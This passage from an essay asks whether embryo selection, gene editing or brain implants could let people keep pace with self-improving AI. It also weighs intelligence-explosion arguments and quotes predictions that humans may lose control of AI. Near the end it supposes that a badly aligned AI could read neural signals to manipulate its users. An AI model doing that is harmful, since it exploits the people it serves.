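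Thorstad has several reasons to expect a slowdown:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first, as anglers first catch the fish that bite readily. The US regulator approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.
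- **One slow step can hold up the rest.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the last tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.
- **Physics sets limits.** The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces more heat.
- **More computing power buys less than it seems to.** The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear gains in performance.

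Thorstad also disputes the evidence for Chalmers' proportionality thesis, the claim that design ability keeps pace with intelligence. Chalmers cites Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person but helped create the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easy ideas were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence and design ability are different things.

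Yudkowsky had already treated the question as one about returns on investment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asks how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in it led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It would have died out if that number had been below one, and exploded if it had been far above one. Self-improving AI could likewise fizzle, grow steadily or explode, depending on whether each improvement leads to a smaller, similar or much larger one.

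Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion because an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own brain, which humans have never been able to do. People used the gains from farming, science and computers to make further discoveries, but not to build themselves larger or faster brains, so history records only what unchanged brains have achieved. Thorstad replies that ideas become harder to find because of the nature of the problem, regardless of who is working on it. Both points seem right, so the outcome depends on whether researchers improve faster than new ideas become harder to find.

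According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), improvements in software alone produce an intelligence explosion only if better AI adds to research capacity faster than new ideas become harder to find. Researchers have already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that an explosion would require each extra point on an index of AI capability to be worth about 15 per cent more research effort. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual figure is about 9 per cent.

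Jaffe and Sherburn argue that better experimental taste could make up the difference, because it gets more progress out of the same computing time. In their calculations, which they call naive extrapolations, progress would sustain itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible if AI directed all the experiments and no money went to human researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under favourable assumptions.

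All such estimates call for caution. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from more hardware. Bottlenecks like those Thorstad describes are also already visible. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that hard-to-automate tasks could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that a shortage of computing power could matter more as other obstacles diminish.

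An intelligence explosion is therefore far from certain, but machines do not need one to win. Thorstad disputes that growth will continue until machines exceed people by several orders of magnitude, whereas winning a race requires only that machines improve faster than people do. If machine ability took five years to double instead of one, the hundredfold human lead in the illustration would still disappear in about 41 years. Human enhancement faces the same obstacles. The easiest ways to improve a brain will run out too, and childhood is a slow step that holds up the rest. Slower machine progress would give people more time and make each delay matter less, but it would put people ahead only if these obstacles slowed machines much more than they slowed human enhancement.

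### Does full intelligence need a conscious mind?

Pearce would object that all these measurements leave out unified consciousness. He thinks that full superintelligence requires it and that digital computers can never have it.

Pearce starts from the binding problem: different groups of brain cells process colours, edges and movements, yet we experience a single scene. He thinks billions of separate cells should no more produce one experience than the people of China would become one mind by holding hands. He infers that something physical must unite the cells, and suggests very brief quantum states that extend across many of them. In his view, an ordinary computer has nothing like this, so it would have no experience, could not investigate experience, and could not understand why anything matters.

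Tegmark has argued that the brain is too warm for such states to last long enough to be useful. Pearce is willing to suppose that they last only about a quadrillionth of a second, and proposes that conscious experience is a rapid succession of them. He thinks future instruments could test this.

Functionalists reject the argument at an earlier point, because they hold that a mind depends on how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. Chalmers, for example, argues that a system that reproduced the brain's internal computational structure as well as its behaviour would also reproduce the important inner aspects of mind. Pearce objects that functionalists never explain why any computation should feel like something. The criticism is fair, but Pearce doesn't explain why anything feels like something either. He assumes that experience is the basic nature of whatever physics describes,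 and uses quantum effects to explain how pieces of experience join together.

Chalmers has two replies that do not depend on settling this. The first is to measure intelligence entirely by behaviour, since a system that produced superintelligent plans and inventions would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The second is that an artificial mind need not be an ordinary digital computer. If brains do rely on special quantum processes, engineers might learn to build machines that use them too, so Pearce's argument rules out at most one kind of machine.

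Progress in AI since 2020 also counts against part of his case. In his paper that year, he wrote that digital computers were "just tools and toys" except for modelling the physical world, and he warned against extrapolating from their victories at chess and quiz games. Six years later, AI agents complete nearly half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and the best model designs some experiments more efficiently than human experts. This work therefore does not require a unified conscious mind, unless the machines have one.

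Pearce could still be right that an unconscious machine would never understand pain as those who feel it do. That would matter a great deal in deciding whether such machines should replace us, but they could outcompete people without that understanding.

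## How much smarter could genetic methods make people, and how soon?

Parents can already buy embryo selection, which might add 5 to 7 points to a child's expected IQ if the companies selling it have measured its accuracy correctly. Scientists have proposed stronger genetic methods, but each requires at least one step that nobody has made work in people. Any method that acts before birth also takes about 25 years to produce an adult who could do research. Only changing the genes of living adults would avoid that wait, and Pearce's biointelligence explosion depends on doing so.

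### How embryo selection works

Thousands of genetic variants, places where one person's DNA differs from another's, influence intelligence, and almost all of them have tiny effects. Embryo selection adds those effects up:

1. Researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to find which variants tend to accompany higher results. This is a genome-wide association study.
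2. They turn the findings into a polygenic score, which counts the favourable variants a person carries and gives more weight to those with stronger associations.
3. A clinic fertilises several of a couple's eggs in the laboratory, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA.
4. A company calculates a score for each embryo and ranks them.
5. The parents choose an embryo, and a doctor transfers it to the womb.

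The procedure leaves the embryos' genes as they are, so the parents get a child they could have had anyway. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

*gain* = *i*(*n*) × *r* × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of IQ among siblings, a measure of how widely they differ. It is about 10.6 points if differences between siblings make up half the variance in the population, whose standard deviation is 15. The correlation *r* measures how well the score tracks IQ differences between siblings, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). The factor *i*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

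If genes account for half of the variance in IQ among siblings, a score that captured every genetic difference would have an *r* of √0.5, or 0.707. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would then add 1.54 × 0.707 × 10.6, or about 11.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, also estimated the maximum gain from ten embryos at 11.5 points. They expected selection on its own to have significant, but probably not drastic, effects over the following 50 years.

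More embryos help little, because *i*(*n*) rises slowly. It is 2.51 for a hundred embryos and 3.24 for a thousand, so going from ten embryos to a thousand would only about double the gain. A better score helps more, which is why the companies compete over *r*.

### What current scores can do

The first careful test of the idea was discouraging. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men to make 500 pairs, then simulated embryos for each pair. The best polygenic score they could build explained only 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. Selecting the embryo with the highest score gained about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the number a typical IVF cycle produces. They calculated that a score explaining four times as much variance would double the gain, since the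 gain is proportional to the square root of the variance explained.

Companies now report scores about that strong. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a New York company backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, released a set of scores called Vitruvian and advertised a gain of 14 IQ points. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company's white paper gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Without the test, parents would in effect choose at random, so the gain should be measured against an average embryo, which halves the figure. Nucleus reports that the score accounts for 19 per cent of the variance in ability between siblings. The formula then gives an *r* of 0.44 and a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos or 5 from five, as the white paper does.

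Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that people with similar DNA also tend to live in the same places and in similar circumstances, so social advantages can look like genetic ones in a genome-wide study. A score that only reflected family prosperity would predict IQ quite well among strangers but could not help parents choose between two of their own embryos. Researchers therefore need to compare siblings, to check whether the one with the higher score also does better on the IQ test.

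Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus, did this with its own score and 4,642 pairs of siblings from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The company reports a correlation of 0.355 within families, nearly nine-tenths of the correlation among people in general, so family background explains little of the score's success. But the test had only 13 questions, so people's results vary a good deal by chance. Herasight corrected for this, which raised the correlation to 0.456 and the gain from choosing among ten embryos from about 5.8 points to 7.4. The correction is reasonable, since genes affect a child's ability and not the errors in a test. However, the corrected result depends on an estimate of the test's reliability, and outsiders cannot reproduce the result because Herasight has kept the details of its score secret.

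The geneticist Sasha Gusev, a critic of the industry, gives a lower ceiling in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. A large study of siblings found that common variants explain 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, so even a perfect score built from them could explain no more. Gusev calculates that selecting among ten embryos would therefore gain at most 6 IQ points. Nucleus's 19 per cent appears to exceed this limit, but Gusev's figure is not corrected for unreliable tests. Herasight's correction would raise his ceiling to about 23 per cent, or nearly 8 points. Nucleus says that its score captures about 62 per cent of the common genetic variance, which implies a ceiling of about 9 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, reached the same number from 2016 evidence.

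So the companies and this critic disagree less than their headline figures suggest. If these estimates are right, selecting among ten embryos using scores built from common variants can gain at most about 8 or 9 points. To go further, researchers would have to include rare variants, which would require the complete genomes of a great many people.

The advertising has drawn stronger criticism than the arithmetic. A week before the Vitruvian launch, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service could accurately identify which embryo would grow up to be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Both sides could have a point, because choosing embryos by score can raise the average result and still usually miss the best one. Karavani and colleagues examined 28 large families with grown children and found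 that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only about a quarter of them, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. At the time, scores for height were much more accurate than scores for IQ.

Individual results would also vary widely. Karavani and colleagues considered parents of average IQ who used a genetic score explaining 15 per cent of the variance in IQ to choose among ten embryos. The child's expected IQ was 106, but 95 per cent of such children would score between 88 and 125, and about one in four would score below the population average.

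Several practical problems reduce the gain further:

- Ten embryos are more than most couples get, and the number falls as women age. Some embryos also fail to produce a baby. If half of ten would fail, the parents are in effect choosing among five.
- Parents who also select for health or height must accept a smaller gain in IQ, because the best embryo for one trait is rarely the best for another.
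- Scores work best for people of European ancestry, who supplied most of the data. Herasight reports that its score keeps about 66 per cent of its strength in African Americans and 59 per cent in East Asian Americans, which would reduce a gain of 7 points to between 4 and 5.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for US fertility doctors, concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening at all. Its objection that the technology is unproven is hard to answer quickly, because nobody has yet followed selected embryos to adulthood. The sibling studies do show that the scores have some predictive power in British adults.

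A gain of 7 IQ points would move an average child to about the 68th percentile, which is a real advantage but far from superintelligence. The effect on a whole society could be larger, because a small shift in the average greatly changes the number of people at the extremes. If every child gained 7 points, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would roughly quadruple, from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 180. This would require every couple to use IVF and most of them to produce ten usable embryos.

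### Selecting several times before a birth

A single round of selection is limited to the combinations of genes that two parents happen to produce. In iterated embryo selection, which Carl Shulman proposed in 2009, scientists would take stem cells from the highest-scoring embryos, grow eggs and sperm from those cells, and combine them to make new embryos. They would then select from these and repeat the process as often as they liked. Each round might take months, rather than the decades of a human generation, and no child would be born until after the final round.

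If each round added 7 points, five rounds would add 35, which would take an average couple's child above 99 per cent of the population. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the EA Forum, suggests that the method could in theory raise inherited traits by several standard deviations. But the gain per round would probably shrink, because each selection uses up some of the variation available to the next, and the markers in a score gradually become less correlated with the variants that affect the brain. Scientists would also have to start with several unrelated couples to avoid severe inbreeding, so the final child would be only distantly related to any of them.

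The unsolved step is growing healthy human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Biologists have done this in mice, and the resulting eggs have produced live pups, but human eggs take much longer to mature and depend on surrounding tissue that is hard to imitate. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a shortcut, moving the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs. The team made and fertilised 82 eggs. About 9 per cent developed to the stage at which clinics transfer embryos, but all of these had abnormal chromosomes.

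Iterated selection could save the time between generations, but even a method that produced apparently normal eggs would need a long period of safety testing. Doctors would want to see healthy children born after one round before they risked five, since faults in the eggs could build up with each round.

### Editing embryos

Editing could in principle give a child variants that neither parent has. For a rough estimate of how many edits a large gain would take, suppose that 10,000 variants affect IQ equally, that the better version of each makes up half of the copies in the population, and that together they account for half of the variance in IQ. Each edited copy would then add about 0.15 points, so a gain of 15 points would take about 100 edits. Some variants matter more than others, so an editor who knew which had the largest effects could achieve the same gain with fewer edits.

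However, nobody has a list of the right edits. A polygenic score uses markers that usually sit near the variants that cause a difference. This is good enough for selecting embryos, because an embryo inherits long stretches of DNA together, but editing a marker without changing the causal variant would do nothing. Researchers would have to identify the causal variants, which takes enormous samples because their effects are so small.

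The other unsolved step is making many edits in one embryo without harming it. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage, an embryo with a hundred edits would have only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding such damage. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, tried to change a single gene but did not produce the exact mutation he intended.

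Several companies hope to do better. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a gathering of about 100 scientists, investors and parents in Berkeley in June 2025, where there was open interest in engineering smarter children as well as preventing disease. Three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, were then considering whether to develop embryo editing for use in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, has since started Origin Genomics. Embryo editing does not yet work for complex traits. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* quotes Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight saying that making many edits at once "may be quite a few years away". Herasight sells embryo selection, so it has some reason to play down a rival method, but the technical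 obstacles support his estimate.

### Would the gains continue beyond the human range?

In the same rough calculation, an average person carries 10,000 better copies out of a possible 20,000. Replacing the other 10,000 would add 1,500 IQ points. The physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, made a similar estimate in a 2014 essay, *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*. He argued that a person with the better version of every variant might be about 100 standard deviations above average.

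An IQ of 1,600 has no meaning, but Hsu makes a serious argument that evolution has left a great deal of useful variation scattered across the population, and that no living person has more than a fraction of it. Animal breeding supports this. At eight weeks, a commercial meat chicken of 2005 weighed more than four times as much as a 1957 chicken on the same diet, a weight far outside the older birds' range. Breeders achieved this mostly by combining variants that chickens already had.

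The fast-growing chickens also suffer from lameness and heart failure, because breeders pushed one trait further than the rest of the body could support. Brains have limits too, such as their demand for energy and the size of the birth canal. Another problem is that researchers have measured each variant's effect in people who carry an ordinary mixture of the others, so two variants that each improve a normal brain could be useless or harmful together. Ordinary people's DNA provides almost no evidence about what happens when someone carries thousands more of the better versions than usual.

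Iterated embryo selection would go through five generations without producing anyone whose intelligence could be tested, so an error in the genetic score would affect every round. Chicken breeders could weigh each generation and correct their mistakes. A UK Biobank study described by Gusev gives some reason to expect errors. Variants that accompanied higher ability in the people who carried them tended to accompany lower ability in carriers' children who had not inherited them, with a correlation of −0.59 between the two effects. Gusev suspects distortions in the data that nobody yet understands, and does not conclude that the genes really work in opposite directions. Such a distortion matters little when parents choose once among ten embryos, but repeated selection could magnify it.

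Genetic methods could plausibly eventually produce many people as able as the best scientists in history, since such people have already existed. Together they would be a formidable research community. But the evidence that human genes could produce a superintelligence is little more than extrapolation.

### Twenty-five years for each generation

Parents who choose the embryo with the best available score in 2027 will add a slightly more capable researcher to the world in about 2052, when the child turns 25. Even on the very optimistic assumption that scientists solve the problem of lab-grown eggs in 2035 and spend only three years on testing and repeated selection, the first children would turn 25 in about 2064. If machine ability doubled every year, it would have doubled more than 35 times by then.

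The delay also rules out a fast feedback loop, since enhanced children would have to grow up before they could improve the method. Unenhanced people could keep improving the technology in the meantime, perhaps quickly with AI's help, but that would not make children grow up faster.

Pearce expects parents to select and later edit their children's genes, raising intelligence and happiness from one generation to the next, but he thinks the gains would build up over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years". He calls this a momentous change but denies that it would be a singularity. His estimate may be too pessimistic, because he was writing about ordinary generations, and iterated selection could fit several rounds of selection into one of those. Genetic improvement would still be far too slow for a race with machines.

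### Editing adults

In Pearce's account, adults would drive the biointelligence explosion by editing their own genes. They would start with single genes and move on to hundreds, using software that hid most of the complexity, as a word processor hides machine code, so only a few of them would need to understand the details. Some would use stem cells to grow extra brain tissue, and might enlarge their skulls to make room for it. Since adults could use each improvement to design the next, they would no longer have to wait for a new generation to grow up.

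The first difficulty is getting the edits into the brain. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease by correcting one letter of DNA in his liver cells. The liver takes up particles from the bloodstream easily, but a barrier of tightly joined cells keeps most of them out of the brain. Doctors treat one rare childhood disorder by injecting a virus carrying a useful gene directly into a small region of the brain. Pearce's plan would require many precise edits in a large share of the brain's neurons, and nobody has a way to deliver them.

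Better engineering might solve the delivery problem, but it is less clear that the edits would do anything once delivered. Genome-wide studies measure the effect of carrying a variant from conception, and many variants probably affect intelligence by influencing how the brain develops before adulthood. Changing such a variant at 40 could therefore have little effect. Pearce's example of mice that learned better with extra copies of the NR2B gene only partly supports editing adults, because scientists added the gene before the mice were born. However, they also made the gene become more active as the mice aged, which suggests that some genes can improve a brain after it has formed.

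Pearce also expects adults to experiment on themselves, because he thinks official trials of genetic enhancement would take decades and few would get past an ethics committee. He compares self-editing to running open-source software instead of letting a large company control your computer. But self-experimenters would struggle to tell which edits had worked. The Infinitesimal notes that when the same person takes an IQ test twice, 30 days apart, the results differ by 8 points on average. Someone who had gained one point would need hundreds of tests before and after the edit to be reasonably sure of it, and practice would raise the later scores anyway.

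Only large improvements would stand out against that much noise, and the known variants have small effects. Self-experimenters could pool their results, but to separate useful edits from chance, age and wishful thinking, they would need a clinical trial, with many participants, an untreated comparison group and years of observation. The fast cycle of editing and testing that Pearce's argument depends on is therefore unavailable for adults too, and a bad edit could also do harm.

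A gene with a much larger effect would change this, especially one outside normal human variation that still worked in a mature brain. Studies of existing human differences would not reveal such a gene, so their failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists. AI might find one by modelling how brain cells work. Until then, adults have more reason to hope that gene therapy will protect their intelligence, for example by delaying dementia, than that it will raise it.

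## Could brain implants let people keep up with AI?

Implants work in adults, so they avoid the twenty-five-year wait that slows genetic enhancement. They already let some paralysed people type, speak and play video games by thought. But the fastest only roughly match an ordinary computer mouse, and nobody has shown that an implant can make a healthy person think better. The evidence suggests that the main limit is how fast the brain works. If so, a faster connection between brain and machine would add little, though people who hope to merge with AI believe that the slow connection is why humans are falling behind.

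### The case for merging

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, made the case for brain implants again in September 2026 in an interview with China's state broadcaster. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026), he said that people communicate at a peak of about 100 bits a second, while computers exchange trillions. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Musk said that even a friendly AI would find talking to a person like talking to a tree, so he thinks any technology that speeds up human communication would improve alignment. Neuralink's ultimate aim is to let people use information fast enough to compete with AI, though he conceded that today's devices fall far short of that.

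Musk does not seem to expect brain implants to be ready in time to let people keep up with AI. *Elon Musk on AI* (Garcia, 2026) reports that he told The Economist in July that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that humans would probably not be in control within ten.

Sam Altman made a broader argument in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge". He feared that humans and machines would come into conflict if both wanted to be the dominant species, and thought that joining them into one team was probably the best case. Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026) recounts that he believed the merge had already started, with phones, search engines and social media. His version doesn't require implants, since a person can work closely with AI through a screen.

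Merge Labs, Sam Altman's brain-computer interface company, announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. It hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound, without putting anything into brain tissue. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that Altman would not have a device implanted in his own head, but would like to think a question and have ChatGPT answer it. Merge Labs says it is planning "in decades rather than years", and machine ability would grow about a millionfold in two decades if it doubled every year.

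### From electrode to decoder

Neuralink's device, which MeteoWeb's *Neuralink ottiene il via libera della FDA per lo studio clinico decisivo* (2026) describes in some detail, works like this:

1. A surgeon removes a small disc of skull. A robot then inserts 64 threads, each finer than a hair, into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans and controls movement. The threads carry 1,024 electrodes.
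2. The user tries to move a hand, or imagines moving it. Neurons fire, and nearby electrodes pick up the electrical pulses.
3. The implant sends the signals wirelessly to a computer.
4. A program called a decoder, which has learned which patterns accompany which movements, works out what the user intended and moves a cursor or selects a letter.

Typing systems usually have one more step. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) explains that a language model turns the decoded letters into coherent text, much as a phone corrects typing mistakes.

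The number of electrodes in an implant, which companies like to advertise, is a poor guide to its performance. According to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, Neuralink's first user, Noland Arbaugh, set a record for cursor control of 4.61 bits a second shortly after his surgery. Within weeks, some of the electrode threads slipped out of his brain. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that Musk put the share of electrodes still working at 10 to 15 per cent. Yet Neuralink announced in May 2024 that, after engineers changed the software, Arbaugh had beaten his record, reaching about 8 bits a second.

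To measure bits per second, researchers usually ask the user to click on targets in a grid. Choosing one square out of 900 conveys log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits, so a user whose correct clicks minus mistakes average one per second scores just under 10 bits a second. Words per minute is easier to understand, but it doesn't reflect delays. Paradromics, which makes a rival implant, points out that two devices can produce the same number of words even though one takes much longer to respond, which would ruin a conversation.

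### The best results so far

Brown University describes a brain implant system that let two people type, one with a spinal cord injury and the other with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. They tried to move their fingers as if on an ordinary keyboard, and the decoder could interpret these attempts after they had copied as few as 30 sentences. The faster typist reached 110 characters a minute and got 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* notes that an implant several years earlier, which decoded imagined handwriting, had reached 90 characters a minute.

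The speech result comes from Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old man with ALS whose own speech is very hard to understand. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and communicated close to 2 million words. The implant has only 256 electrodes, in a brain region that coordinates speech. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that the system got 99 per cent of his words right.

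Neuralink published its own results in January 2026, when it had 21 participants. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several of them matched able-bodied people using a mouse, who manage 8 to 10 bits a second. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) explains that, to type, participants paired ten letters with ten imagined fingers.

| Task | People | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor (Tesla North) | Several of Neuralink's 21 participants | 8 to 10 bits a second; over 10 for one man |
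| Typing (Tesla Mag) | Some of the same participants | Up to 40 words a minute |
| Typing (Brown University) | 2 | Up to 22 words a minute |
| Speaking (UC Davis Health) | 1 | 56 words a minute on average |

All of these devices read from the brain, and writing into it is much less advanced. Neuralink's Blindsight would turn pictures from a camera into electrical pulses in the visual cortex, bypassing the eyes. Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que "pronto" llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026) says the company had not reported implanting it in a human by November 2026. Stimulation has, however, made monkeys move their eyes as if they had seen something. Musk announced on 3 December that the first human implant would come soon, and he has compared the early picture quality to Atari graphics.

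Devices that stimulate the eye or ear have done better. In a 2025 trial of a chip implanted under the retina, 26 of the 32 people tested after a year could see meaningfully more detail, and cochlear implants have given hearing to more than a million people. But both supply a missing sense through existing nerve pathways, and no device has put a fact or a skill into anyone's brain.

Musk has also predicted much faster progress than Neuralink has made. In July 2024 he predicted that the company would have a thousand patients by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* reports that it had just over 30 in November 2026, when US regulators allowed it to begin a trial that could support an application to sell its implant.

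### Neurons recorded and the growth of AI

The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. If each of Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes recorded one neuron, it would take ten more doublings, or about 70 years at that rate, to reach a million neurons, which is still only about one in 80,000 of those in the human brain.

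Neuralink hopes to go faster. In January 2026 Musk promised a next implant with "3X capability" by the end of the year, according to El Español's *Elon Musk quiere curar la ceguera este año* (2026). If that means three times as many electrodes, and the company could triple the number again every three years, its implants would have a million electrodes in about 19 years.

Transmission speed has improved at a similarly modest rate. Three people in a 2017 Stanford study reached 1.4 to 3.7 bits a second, and the best Neuralink users now exceed 10. That is roughly a doubling every six years, though the devices and tests differed. AI models' results on research problems have recently doubled in quality about every 14.6 months. If both trends lasted seven years, the models' results would improve about 54-fold, while interfaces would become a little more than twice as fast.

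Neither neuron counts nor bits per second measure intelligence, so the comparison is loose. It also understates what implants could do, because their decoders are AI systems and improve as AI does. Harrell speaks faster through 256 electrodes than Neuralink's users type through 1,024, largely because speaking is faster than typing and his decoder is very good. Better software could therefore bring implants up to the speed of healthy hands and voices without many more electrodes. But people who want to compete with AI need implants that are far faster than that.

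### How fast can people think?

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, doubt that any implant could do so. These two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology estimate that human thought and action run at about 10 bits a second. Their simplest example is an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist conveys

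2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing to argue that the mind is slow, not just the fingers. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. A recent record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second, and needed only a little longer to make the moves. If hands were the main obstacle, memorising the cube would have taken far less time than turning it.

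Other tasks give similar figures. People memorise random binary digits at about 5 bits a second and recognise objects at 30 to 50. Estimates for speech are 13 or 39, depending on the method, so "about 10" means between 5 and 50. The senses take in roughly a billion bits a second, so an error of a factor of five hardly affects the comparison.

By the formula used for typists, Harrell's implant conveys 4.7 bits a second. Implants can therefore do a great deal for people who cannot move or speak, but a healthy person's hands and voice already transmit about as much as that person can decide to say. Discover's *The information entering our brains dwarfs the amount coming out* reports Zheng and Meister's prediction that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second.

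Musk's argument would fail even at his figure of 100 bits a second. At 10 bits a second, someone awake for 16 hours a day who lived to 80 would convey about 17 billion bits in a lifetime. A computer sending a trillion bits a second could transmit all of it in a sixtieth of a second. If the person conveyed 100 bits a second instead, the computer would need a sixth of a second.

### Replies to the estimate

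In their 2025 reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that Zheng and Meister leave out the unconscious work of controlling a body, such as keeping one's balance. Zheng and Meister had considered a different kind of unconscious processing, in which the brain absorbs detail from everything it sees. They cited kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted, but learning that most lines were vertical amounted to only about two bits.

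That example doesn't deal with balance, and Sauerbrei and Pruszynski are right that a brain does much more than its deliberate choices reveal. But to keep up with AI, people need to reason and decide faster, and transmitting their sense of balance more quickly would not help.

The other reply is Matt Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Angle runs Paradromics, so he has a commercial reason to defend fast implants. But he accepts a range of 10 to 50 bits a second, and says it seems to upend stories of transcendence through implants, because they assume that input and output are what hold people back.

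He defends fast implants on other grounds. He argues that a device may need to record the brain in great detail to extract a short message, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a few characters on a number plate. He also argues that people care about experience as well as results. He imagines a fairground game in which the player throws a ball into the left hoop after seeing a cat and the right hoop after seeing a dog. Each choice conveys one bit of information. A paralysed player could tell a robot "left", but would miss the throwing, which is most of the fun.

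These are good reasons to build better implants for people who have lost their sight or movement, but not to expect faster thought. Paradromics says its device has exceeded 200 bits a second in benchmark tests. If it can do that in everyday use, the link is already faster than the user's thinking.

A faster link could still give an AI more information about its user. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, roughly the same rate as all of a person's behaviour. An AI that could read thousands of neurons might notice doubt or discomfort that the user never put into words. This supports Musk's claim about alignment better than his claim about competition, because the AI would understand the person better without the person understanding the AI any better. The extra information would help only if the AI was already trying to serve its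 user, since a badly aligned AI could use the same signals to manipulate people.

### The brain's own format

Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion about getting information into the brain. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that screens already bring people information from the internet, and the visual cortex is very good at taking in words, so an implant that merely delivered more data would have little advantage over reading. To load a skill directly, an implant would have to connect in just the right way with a person's existing thoughts, beliefs and abilities. They call this the problem of the brain's "data format" and think scientists are far from solving it.

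Copying knowledge from one brain to another is hard because, as far as neuroscientists know, the brain stores most of what it learns by changing the strength of connections among huge numbers of neurons. Two people who take the same French course undergo different changes in different cells. An engineer could not copy one person's French into the other without knowing how the second brain already represented words, sounds and grammar. Reading an intended movement, such as moving a cursor, is much easier, partly because the user can see where the cursor goes and adjust.

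Yudkowsky and Soares leave open the possibility of loading knowledge into a brain, and AI might eventually work out the format. But by then AI would already be doing neuroscience that no human could, so the discovery would come too late to keep people from falling behind. Yudkowsky and Soares add that machines would have the same advantages on a larger scale. If a person could control ten computers by thought, an AI could control a million, ten thousand times faster.

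In 1993, Vinge thought a slow link between brain and computer was feasible because people learn flexibly, so engineers would not need to target exactly the right neurons. He wrote that even 100 bits a second would be of great use to stroke victims. Thirty-three years later, the best implants in patients reach about a tenth of that. Vinge also thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but engineers would need to understand the fine structure of vision and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a high-speed path to those the brain already has would be far harder.

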